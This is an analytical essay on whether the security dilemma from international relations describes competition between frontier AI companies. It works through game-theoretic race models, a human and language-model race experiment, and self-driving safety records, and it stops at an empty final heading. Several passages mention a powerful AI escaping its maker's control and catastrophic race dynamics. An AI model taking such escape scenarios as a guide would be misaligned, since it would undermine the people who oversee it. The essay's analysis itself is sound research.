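# Does the security dilemma describe competition between AI companies?

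## The security dilemma and what it assumes about states

In international relations, a security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one actor takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke matching steps, though none wants conflict. Scholars developed the idea around 1950 to explain why states that would all be content with peace still arm against each other and sometimes fight. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied it to competition between frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, but they disagree about how well it fits. Some hold that companies race much as states do, others that commercial rivalry is milder, and others that it is worse. Much of the disagreement is about what the dilemma requires, which is more than rivalry or fear.

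### How the spiral starts

The political scientist John Herz (1950) named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He described groups that live side by side and interact but belong to no larger unit that could protect them. Each group worries that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to protect itself. The others see that power grow, feel less safe and prepare for the worst in turn. Since no group can ever feel entirely secure, the process has no natural end. Herz wrote of "men, or groups, or their leaders", which could include companies, but the dilemma applies to them only if they are in the situation he described.

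Political scientists call that situation anarchy, meaning only that no authority above the actors can enforce agreements. Even a continent of calm and prosperous sovereign states is anarchic in this sense. Anarchy makes promises harder to rely on. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) pointed out that leaders who sincerely want to keep things as they are cannot bind their successors, or even their own later selves, to the same course. A neighbour that disarms because it trusts their current goodwill therefore takes the risk that the goodwill will not last.

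The security dilemma also depends on doubt about what other states want. The historian Herbert Butterfield put this doubt at the centre of his 1951 account, arguing that people know they mean no harm and find it very hard to see how anyone could honestly think otherwise. Jervis gives the example of Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who assured a Senate committee in 1949 that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. On that reasoning, a Soviet objection would itself be proof of bad intent. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) contrasts the concept's two founders. Herz thought that fear creates a structure of conflict between groups, while Butterfield traced the fear to a failure of understanding. The difference matters because talking may clear up a misunderstanding but will not by itself provide an enforcer.

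Doubt about other states' intentions matters more because military equipment often doesn't reveal them. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that could do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Booth and Wheeler make the same point with a shield, which looks harmless until its owner also picks up a sword. Russian and Chinese planners have reasoned this way about American missile defences. Jervis contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars.

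So other states respond. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reckoned that a British line alone would give Britain a defensive advantage, while a Russian line alone would give Russia an offensive one. If both countries built, the advantages would cancel out and a good deal of money would have been spent. He favoured building, and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

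In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) reads Jervis as showing that this kind of spiral has a rational basis, because states that seek only security can end up competing without anyone making a mistake. Booth and Wheeler reserve the term "security dilemma" for the predicament itself, in which a government must decide how to interpret the other side and then how to respond. They call the mutual hostility that may result a "security paradox". On their account, the dilemma ends once a government concludes that its rival is a definite threat, and what remains is a problem of strategy. Some rivals really are threats. Jervis writes that British leaders in the 1930s were so wary of provoking a merely nervous Germany that they mistook Hitler for a man with limited grievances.

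### How much trust restraint needs

Jervis explains the logic with Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if all of them keep their posts. If one leaves to chase a passing rabbit, he will eat, though less well, and the others will get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts his companions will chase the rabbit. More generally, a stag hunt is a game in which each player prefers restraint if the other also shows restraint, so the obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust.

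Jervis gives only the order of preference, but numbers make the point sharper. Take two states, and let each get 4 if both show restraint, 3 if it arms alone, 2 if both arm, and 0 if it shows restraint while the other arms. Let p be the chance that the other restrains itself. Then

restraint is worth 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p,

arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Restraint is the better choice only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must exceed two thirds. A government that puts the chance of its neighbour's restraint at 60%, and would much prefer that both held back, still does better to arm (an expected payoff of 2.6 against 2.4). The neighbour can make the same calculation, and each knows that the other can, so doubt on either side increases doubt on the other.

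Cooperation is harder with more players. If one desertion loses the stag for everyone, each hunter in a party of five needs all four others to stay. If the hunters decide independently, each of those four must be about 90% likely to stay to give more than a two-thirds chance that they all do.

The threshold, or how sure a state must be of its neighbour's restraint before restraint makes sense, depends on the payoffs. It falls from two thirds to one half if mutual restraint is worth one point more, if either arming alone or mutual arming is worth one point less, or if the payoff for a lone restrainer rises from 0 to 1. If that last payoff instead drops to −10, something close to destruction, the state has to be more than 92% sure. Jervis thinks this payoff drives the dilemma most strongly. States that can survive a betrayal can wait to see what others do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain,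 an island, let minor disturbances on the Continent pass, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. Similarly, in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a safety margin to withstand a Soviet lead, while advocates expected such a lead to be catastrophic.

Better information can also build trust. According to Jervis, inspection helps, and so does dividing one large bargain into a series of small ones, because each betrayal then does little damage and the other side discovers it early.

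As Jervis himself says, the parable leaves out part of the security dilemma. A hunter who runs after a rabbit deprives his companions of dinner, but the rabbit doesn't endanger them. In the security dilemma, what a state acquires to protect itself also threatens its neighbour.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the race to the bottom

Writers on AI often conflate the security dilemma with two other ideas. One is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Swapping each player's two highest payoffs in the stag hunt turns it into a prisoner's dilemma.

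| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 4 | 3 |
| This player arms alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| This player shows restraint alone | 0 | 0 |
| Restraint is the better choice | if the other's restraint is more than two-thirds likely | never, in a single round |

With the new numbers, restraint is worth 3p and arming 2 + 2p, so arming is worth more at every probability. Even a side certain that the other will hold back gets 4 from arming and only 3 from restraint. Reassurance can be enough in a stag hunt, but here it doesn't make restraint the better choice. That requires either a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for defection, or a game that repeats indefinitely, which Jervis thinks can be treated much like a stag hunt. If mutual arming becomes the worst outcome for both sides, the game becomes Chicken. A player who expects the other to arm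 then does best to hold back, so each has a reason to appear committed to arming.

The other idea is the race to the bottom, in which competitors cut safety in turn to avoid falling behind, and end with the same ranking and more risk. For example, two manufacturers might each test a product for six months. One cuts testing to four months and gets ahead, the other follows, and this continues until neither tests at all. They are then level again, but the product is more dangerous. The incentives may well be those of a prisoner's dilemma, but neither firm has armed against the other. Each has given up safety to improve its competitive position, whereas a state in a security dilemma is trying to make itself safer.

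Moreover, much of the added danger may fall on customers and bystanders. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on others and that the decision-maker therefore doesn't take into account. Externalities can arise without a rival, so a monopolist that never pays for the injuries its product causes will also test too little.

Confusing these ideas is harmful because they have different remedies. Companies in a stag hunt mainly need good evidence about each other, while companies in a prisoner's dilemma need either somebody who can punish defection or the prospect of dealing with each other for a long time. Where the harm falls on outsiders, companies that trust one another completely could still settle on a level of safety that suits only themselves.

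### When arms alarm and when they do not

Anarchy is constant among states, yet some periods are far more peaceful than others. Jervis argues that part of this variation depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage and whether an observer can tell the two apart.

Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. Jervis divides this into two questions. The first is whether a state can offset a dollar of its rival's attacking forces with less than a dollar of defence. If it can, each reply can be smaller than the build-up that prompted it, and the arms race gradually ends. The second is whether striking first brings a large advantage. If it does, a crisis is dangerous even between governments that want peace. Beliefs about these questions can matter as much as the facts. Before 1914, most European decision makers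 expected the next war to resemble Bismarck's quick, easy victories, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Although nothing can block nuclear weapons, Jervis thinks they work like a strong defence because an attacker would be destroyed in turn.

A fortress is the clearest example of a recognisably defensive weapon, because it cannot be used to invade. A state that relies on forts and a small army to man them makes itself safer while threatening almost no one. If peaceful states buy forts and aggressive ones buy heavy mobile guns, neighbours can infer a state's intentions from what it buys and get some warning of aggression, and negotiators know which weapons to ban. Jervis thinks a clear distinction between offence and defence nearly eliminates the dilemma, while a defensive advantage only eases it.

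Booth and Wheeler report that strategists regard the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons as meaningless once weapons are used in combination. Jervis concedes that some cases are unclear, such as the air defences Egypt needed to attack Israel in 1973, but he holds that many others are clearly offensive or defensive. His two variables together give four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
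|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell offence from defence | Doubly dangerous. Europe before 1914 came close. | A security dilemma, but states may find compatible policies. Most of history looks like this. |
| Observers can tell them apart | No security dilemma. Aggression is possible, with some warning. | Doubly stable. |

### Five conditions

Stripped of its military examples, the argument rests on five conditions.

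1. No authority stands above the actors. Where courts and police work, a promise is worth more than the goodwill of whoever made it. Formal authority is not quite the whole matter, though. Jervis finds the same dilemma in a dark alley, where a police officer faces a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon. Law binds both of them, but it cannot protect either in time.
2. Survival is at stake. For a state the ultimate price of misplaced trust is its sovereignty. The arithmetic above is very sensitive to this, and an actor that can lose a round and recover has much less reason to move first.
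3. The actors can harm one another, and can do so with the means they use to protect themselves. Falling behind in relative gains (what an actor gains compared with a rival) is unpleasant, but it is not yet exposure to attack.
4. Intentions are uncertain. If everyone knew that everyone else wanted peace, arms would frighten nobody. If everyone knew that one of them wanted conquest, the task would be to stop it.
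5. The actors are separate and lasting. Each has a safety of its own, distinct from that of the others, and expects to face the same neighbours for a long time. Separateness can weaken even among states: after Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed.

States meet these five conditions to different degrees, which is partly why the dilemma is much more severe for some than for others. Whether AI companies meet each condition is an open factual question.

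### A theory borrowed from markets

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) modelled the international system on microeconomics, so companies are less foreign to this body of theory than they may seem. Firms in a market each look after themselves, and nobody designs the market that results. Once it exists, it constrains all of them, and competition pushes even dissimilar firms to behave similarly. Waltz thought that states create an international system in the same unplanned way and are then constrained by it. Market theory assumes a motive for firms without describing each firm's character. Waltz did the same for states, but assumed that they seek survival rather than profit. He used "structure" to mean a horizontal arrangement of authority, in which political units have to help themselves, as Ruggie (1983) explained in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*.

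Waltz took from economics the picture of self-regarding competitors that discipline one another, and applied it to states, which have no government above them. Describing AI companies as states under anarchy applies the picture to firms again, but with a lack of enforcement that was not in the economic model. Firms compete under law, and a government enforces their contracts and forbids them to destroy each other's property. Firms also fail often, and a bankrupt company's staff and assets pass to other companies, whereas states seldom disappear, and conquest can be a disaster for the people inside them. Fierce competition between companies is therefore poor evidence that they are in a security dilemma, since the market model included fierce competition before anyone applied it to states.

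In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) analysed AI developers and states in the same way. Most discussion at the time divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse, which focuses attention on the final cause of harm, a faulty system or a malicious user. They added a structural perspective for the many situations in which changing one agent's behaviour would have little effect on the risk. Their questions about a new technology cover the ideas above: whether it blurs the line between defensive and offensive actions, creates trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or makes a contest look winner-take-all. They apply the same reasoning to commercial pressure, as in Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018, and to autonomous weapons. Bob Work, an American defence official, expected the United States to adopt such weapons only if its adversaries did and gained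 an advantage in speed.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not expect the same remedy to be available within countries and between them. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can write rules and assign liability for all competitors, and the biggest obstacle in practice tends to be that regulators lack resources and competence. Between countries, a competent regulator would not be enough, because no legitimate authority above governments can put its rules into effect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were describing what domestic institutions can do, and those institutions may still do very little. If a government declines to regulate, its companies are for the time being in a position closer to that of states, though the government can still regulate them later.

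## The view that AI companies race as states do

The first view holds that companies can fall into the same trap as states because the trap comes from incentives, not sovereignty. Suppose that several actors each stand to lose a great deal if another reaches a goal first, that each can go faster by taking more risk, and that none can rely on the others to hold back. Each will then take more risk than it would like, whether it is a state or a company.

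The obvious objection is that companies live under law. Defenders of the view can answer that an authority must also be able to act before the race is over. They can cite Jervis's police officer in the dark alley, whom the law binds but cannot protect in time. Similarly, a court may fine a company for an unsafe product some years after its release, when the product may already have settled who leads the industry. A fine also does little after a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

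### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) put this reasoning into a simple mathematical model. The paper leaves open whether its "teams" are companies or governments. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's level of safety matters.

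A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, full enmity, and full knowledge of each other's capabilities. If both are completely safe, the first wins with a score of −0.2 against −0.4. The second can overtake it by cutting its own safety to 0.7, which raises its score to −0.1. The first then cuts its safety to 0.8 and leads again with a score of 0. The cuts continue until the second team has no safety left and a score of 0.6, and the first has to lower its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead. The stronger team still wins, as it would have if both had stayed safe, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 80%.

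In general, if the leader's safety is s and the gap in capability is Δ, the weaker team can overtake only by accepting a safety of s − Δ. Winning is then worth s − Δ to it, and losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity. The weaker team stops trying when the two are equal, at s = Δ/e. The leader's safety is therefore the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, halving enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.4, and at an enmity of 0.2 the leader can be completely safe.

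At full enmity, only the leader in this example loses by racing, since the weaker team gets nothing either way. Lowering enmity to one half gives the teams a shared interest in restraint, because racing then makes both worse off. The leader gets 0.4 from the race, compared with 1 if both teams chose complete safety, and the weaker team gets 0.2 instead of 0.5.

The model also gives average risks over many races, in which each team draws its capability at random between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means that skill counts for more and recklessness for less. With the maximum set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

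| | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Every team knows all capabilities | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams usually raises it too, partly because the runner-up is then likely to be closer to the leader. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

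Surprisingly, teams in the model are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, because none of them can react to a close rival. The safety ranking of the other two cases can reverse if enmity and the importance of skill are both low. The finding need not contradict Jervis's view that inspection eases a security dilemma, because it concerns a different kind of information. Inspection shows whether a rival is keeping its word, whereas teams in the model learn how close their rivals are and already know what those rivals want. Armstrong and colleagues do warn, however, that secrecy about capabilities can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

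Because the model includes no doubt about motives, it describes a race to the bottom and not, strictly, a security dilemma. It shows that a spiral requires neither misunderstanding nor an army, but it assumes a single finish line, a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and precautions that always slow a competitor down. Companies race like this only to the extent that their industry has those features.

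### The argument applied to companies

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made the first full version of the argument for companies. All three were then at OpenAI, a frontier developer. They argued that the usual pressures on companies to make safe products, which come from customers, liability and regulation, are each weaker for AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, and regulators have little ability to measure it. Much of the harm would fall on third parties, and it might exceed what a company or its insurer could pay.

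They also asked why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market pressure already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. This supports the view that incentives matter more than the type of actor, but it also means that a legislature could change the incentives. They worried about speed, because if one system put its developer years ahead, customers and courts would react too late to influence how the company had built it. Very rapid progress would also make the race more like a single round than a repeated game, which would remove one of the main reasons to cooperate.

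A company "cooperates", in their terms, if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level. It can go on competing in every other way. Let p be its estimate of the chance that its rival cooperates. Cooperation is the better choice if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d,

where a is the payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. This is the same comparison that the state in the stag hunt had to make. Each of their five factors favours cooperation by changing one term.

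| Factor | Effect on the comparison | An example among AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Raises p | A company is open about its intentions and its safety work |
| Shared upside | Raises a | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | Raises b | A careful company keeps its customers when a rival rushes ahead |
| Low advantage | Lowers c | A regulator fines the company that cuts safety |
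| Shared downside | Lowers d | Courts hold every careless company liable |

The factors interact. When two leading companies are close together, each gains more by cutting safety while the other does not, so each has less reason to trust the other. Disagreement about the danger also reduces trust. A company that thinks the risk is small sees little harm in rushing, so its more cautious rivals expect it to rush.

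Askell and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may not be in such a race, since AI may not offer a first-mover advantage, a lasting benefit from being the first to reach a capability or a market. A company that arrives later can use the leader's research, learn from its mistakes with customers and wait until the rules are clear, and some economists think these benefits often outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues therefore present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, with "at least a moderate first mover advantage". A permanent contest to stay ahead would produce the same pressure as a race with an end, provided that several companies are in it and no leader is entrenched.

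To examine a bad case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this and warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling. Talk of a race can also be self-fulfilling, because a company that constantly hears that its rivals will defect has less reason to hold back.

### The race in the laboratory

While these models describe what calculating players would do, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

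If both players chose Safe in a round, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or half of that in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

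The experimenters had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. A player's general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how that player would race. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

They found their positive results by looking through the data afterwards. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. In a fuller version, the ratio is 1.8. But in the type of statistical model they had registered in advance, it is only 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

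The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind went with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. That result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the analysis excludes each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play instead. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations establishes causation.

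Distrust is unlikely to explain all of the Unsafe play. Some participants may simply have wanted to win, or have misjudged the odds. Suppose that each player had to choose between always Safe and always Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, two Safe players would expect 59 units each, and two Unsafe players 27.2 each. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe player would expect 48.6 units and the Safe player 5.4. This is a stag hunt, and a player should choose Safe if the other is more than 68% likely to. With a maximum risk of 90%, it is still a stag hunt, but the threshold falls to about 3%. A player who thought only about expected earnings would then nearly always choose Safe, yet participants in the 90% group played no more safely than those in the 60% group. The comparison is rough, because real players could mix Safe and Unsafe moves, and one Unsafe move against a player who is always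 Safe wins the race at little risk.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The human players' share was 56%. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. When told to act as a risk-seeking executive rather than a cautious one, the models chose Unsafe more often, by 50 to 98 percentage points depending on the model.

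It isn't clear that such models follow the game. In a separate test, a small model (Qwen2.5-7B) recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how the race would stand after a move only 22% of the time. The follow-up also included races with three to five players, in which Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players. This isn't a fair test of the prediction that more teams mean more danger, because the payoffs and prompt length changed too. The results are better evidence of how easily a prompt can steer a model than of how companies behave.

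A laboratory game can show that strangers with no territory, army or history of conflict may start to match each other's risks. This is useful to the first view, which depends on the pattern appearing in actors other than states. The game can't show that companies face these payoffs, because the experimenters chose them. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. The players couldn't talk to each other or make agreements, no regulator was watching, and a setback hurt only the winner. Companies also make decisions through boards, lawyers and staff, and they have far more than £2 at stake.

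### Which game the companies are playing

Many writers describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. The label appears in the title of a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, objects that this description leaves out the risk of a shared catastrophe. If a powerful AI might escape its maker's control and kill everyone, then building it is dangerous for the builder even if no one else builds one.

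In the essay's model, two sides can each build or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. The winner of a race gains W and the loser loses W, unless the winner loses control of its AI. That happens with probability q, and both sides then lose D. If both build, each is equally likely to win. Suppose W is 1 and D is 9.

| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds alone | 0.5 | −1.0 |
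| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| This side pauses alone | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

The game changes at q = W/(W + D), or 10% in this example, where building alone stops being worthwhile. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, since it matters only if the other side builds. Above the threshold, an agreement would need good verification but, strictly speaking, no punishment. An earlier essay in TIME made the related point that the best move in such a race is to leave it, and that people can talk, make commitments and lobby for rules.

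This is a good objection to calling the race a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't show that companies aren't in a security dilemma. Jervis used a stag hunt to explain the security dilemma, so if the essay is right, AI companies resemble his states more closely than the label "prisoner's dilemma" suggests. If q is 20%, a side should still pause only if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to pause. If q is 12%, that threshold rises to 81%.

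Defenders can also point out that a company may race to build something it would rather nobody had. In the right-hand column, building has a negative value but is still better than pausing while the other side builds. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a company could release its own winning system despite thinking it worse than no system at all, but only if it thought a rival's system would be even worse.

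*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for a whole industry. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the paper's model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives. Beyond a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, applies the same kind of reasoning to the United States and China, so economists are already using similar models for companies and states.

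The payoffs also differ from person to person. The TIME essay concedes that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal. For them W is larger relative to D, so the catastrophe has to be more likely before restraint becomes attractive. A commenter on the LessWrong essay adds that somebody who expects advanced AI to cure ageing may see a personal reason to hurry. The catastrophe would also harm people outside any one company, so much of the harm is an externality for that company.

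The essay argues that the heads of the leading companies think the danger is high enough for cooperation to make sense by their own judgment. It notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the risk at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". With the payoffs in the table, the game changes at exactly 10%, and "not zero" could mean a risk above or below that. The disagreement matters because a single optimist can be enough to start a race. A company that puts the risk at 5% will build regardless of what the others do. A rival that puts it at 20% and knows this will do better to build too, although it would have paused if the other company had shared its fears.

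## The view that company races are milder

The second view holds that the security dilemma is the wrong model for AI companies because they don't operate under anarchy. A frontier developer can't lawfully sabotage a rival's data centre, and a rival that suffered such an attack would go to the police and the courts instead of arming itself. Courts also enforce contracts between companies. A better chatbot may take a competitor's customers, but it doesn't expose the competitor to attack. Competition between AI companies therefore fails to meet two of the dilemma's five conditions, the lack of an authority and the ability to do each other harm.

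A third assumption of the security dilemma, that survival is at stake, is also weaker for companies. When a company loses, a competitor buys it or its owners close it. Investors lose money and staff look for other jobs, but they don't face military occupation, as the people of a defeated state might. A company can therefore risk waiting to see what its rivals do, as Britain could after the Napoleonic Wars.

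None of this prevents companies from cutting back on safety to get ahead. Defenders of the view can accept that, but they regard it as a race to the bottom, and legislatures have ended many such races.

### Making companies bear the cost

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects will take decades to spread. They point out that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, such as those in garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mining. Companies could pass the cost of accidents to workers and customers, who found it hard to judge the danger. Once regulation made the companies bear that cost, the race went away. Governments can do this with standards and inspections, liability for harm, or labels that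 disclose what buyers can't see.

The earlier numbers for the prisoner's dilemma show why this works. Each company gets 3 if both are careful, 4 if it alone cuts safety, 2 if both do, and 0 if it alone is careful. Now suppose that a company that cuts safety also expects to pay F for the accidents that follow. If p is the chance that its rival is careful, then

care is worth 3p,

cutting safety is worth (4 − F)p + (2 − F)(1 − p) = 2 + 2p − F.

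Care is the better choice for a company if p, the probability that its rival is careful, is greater than 2 − F. This is never true when F is 1 or less. When F is 1.5, the game is a stag hunt, and a company should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. When F is above 2, care is better whatever the rival does, so the companies don't need to trust each other.

However, F is an expected cost, so it depends on how likely the company is to have to pay. If victims can trace the harm to its source only half the time, a payment of 3 has an expected cost of 1.5, and the game between the companies is a stag hunt again.

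### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to countries. A country that tolerates careless uses of AI will suffer most of the accidents itself, so they see no straightforward reason for countries to compete in carelessness. They compare this with nuclear technology, where states raced to build weapons but there was no equivalent race in power generation. Nuclear power accidents hurt people nearby, and the resulting backlash held the industry back in many countries.

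The comparison leaves out military AI and cyberattacks on other countries, and it covers the use of AI systems more than their development. It also holds only if the harm stays within one country. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders in 1986, and a faulty AI system can cross them much more easily. Nuclear companies also never bore the full cost of their risks. The United States Congress capped their liability in 1957, when private insurers were unwilling to cover the worst accidents, so safety has depended heavily on licensing and inspection.

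### Four self-driving companies

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence from AI itself is about self-driving cars. Alphabet's Waymo had a reputation for caution and the best safety record of the four companies they compare. General Motors' Cruise expanded more aggressively and did worse on safety. Critics often accused Tesla of using its customers as testers, and Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for its lax attitude toward safety. By 2025 Waymo was ahead, Cruise was about to shut down, Uber had sold its unit, and Tesla was facing lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators.

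Uber's worst accident happened in March 2018, when one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving, and the human safety driver was looking away from the road. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in 2020. The turning point for Cruise was an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, when another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General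 Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a little over a year later.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety caused success and wasn't merely correlated with it. Cruise is their best case, because a company can't carry passengers without permits. But state officials suspended those permits, which suggests that regulation played a larger part than the "small but helpful" one they give it. The evidence from Uber is weaker. Uber kept its self-driving unit for more than two years after the crash, and by the time of the sale it was losing money and the pandemic had hit its main business. Four companies are also a small sample, and other things could explain both safety and success. Waymo had a rich and patient owner, which made it easier to go slowly, and better software makes a car both safer and easier to sell.

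Waymo has since grown quickly. According to Lautier's *Robotaxis*, its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in September 2024 to about 500,000 two years later. DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) reported that the company intended to go from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. But its safety record looks more complicated than it did in 2025.

Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and it resumed them in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On 5 November three of its cars entered another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The company then suspended freeway rides in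 its other markets (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

The company has also had trouble with school buses. In December 2025 it issued a recall to stop its cars from passing buses that were letting children on or off. In Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), federal regulators say most of the violations came after Waymo had declared the fix complete. In at least one, described in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car stopped and asked a human remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on, and the assistant wrongly answered no. Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations around school buses since March 2026.

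The freeway ban partly supports the view that company races are milder, because a regulator acted within days of the November incidents and Waymo went further than the order required. But Waymo's rides had multiplied while it issued repeated recalls, so growth in passenger demand doesn't seem to have depended on how the cars behaved around schoolchildren. Waymo's cars may still be much safer than human drivers. The company claims a fivefold reduction in injury crashes, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

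It is not yet clear how safe Tesla's cars are. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) counts 43 incident reports on Tesla's robotaxis in federal data, with a median speed of 1 mph before the crash. Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles in 2026, but that figure excludes trips with a safety monitor on board. The company also kept its descriptions of four test-car crashes confidential. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), the pseudonymous critic Motorhead reads the federal crash reports as showing that both Tesla's robotaxis and its driver-assistance system are getting worse. If specialists can't agree on which cars are safe, ordinary passengers are unlikely to know.

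### Social media and the limits of customer choice

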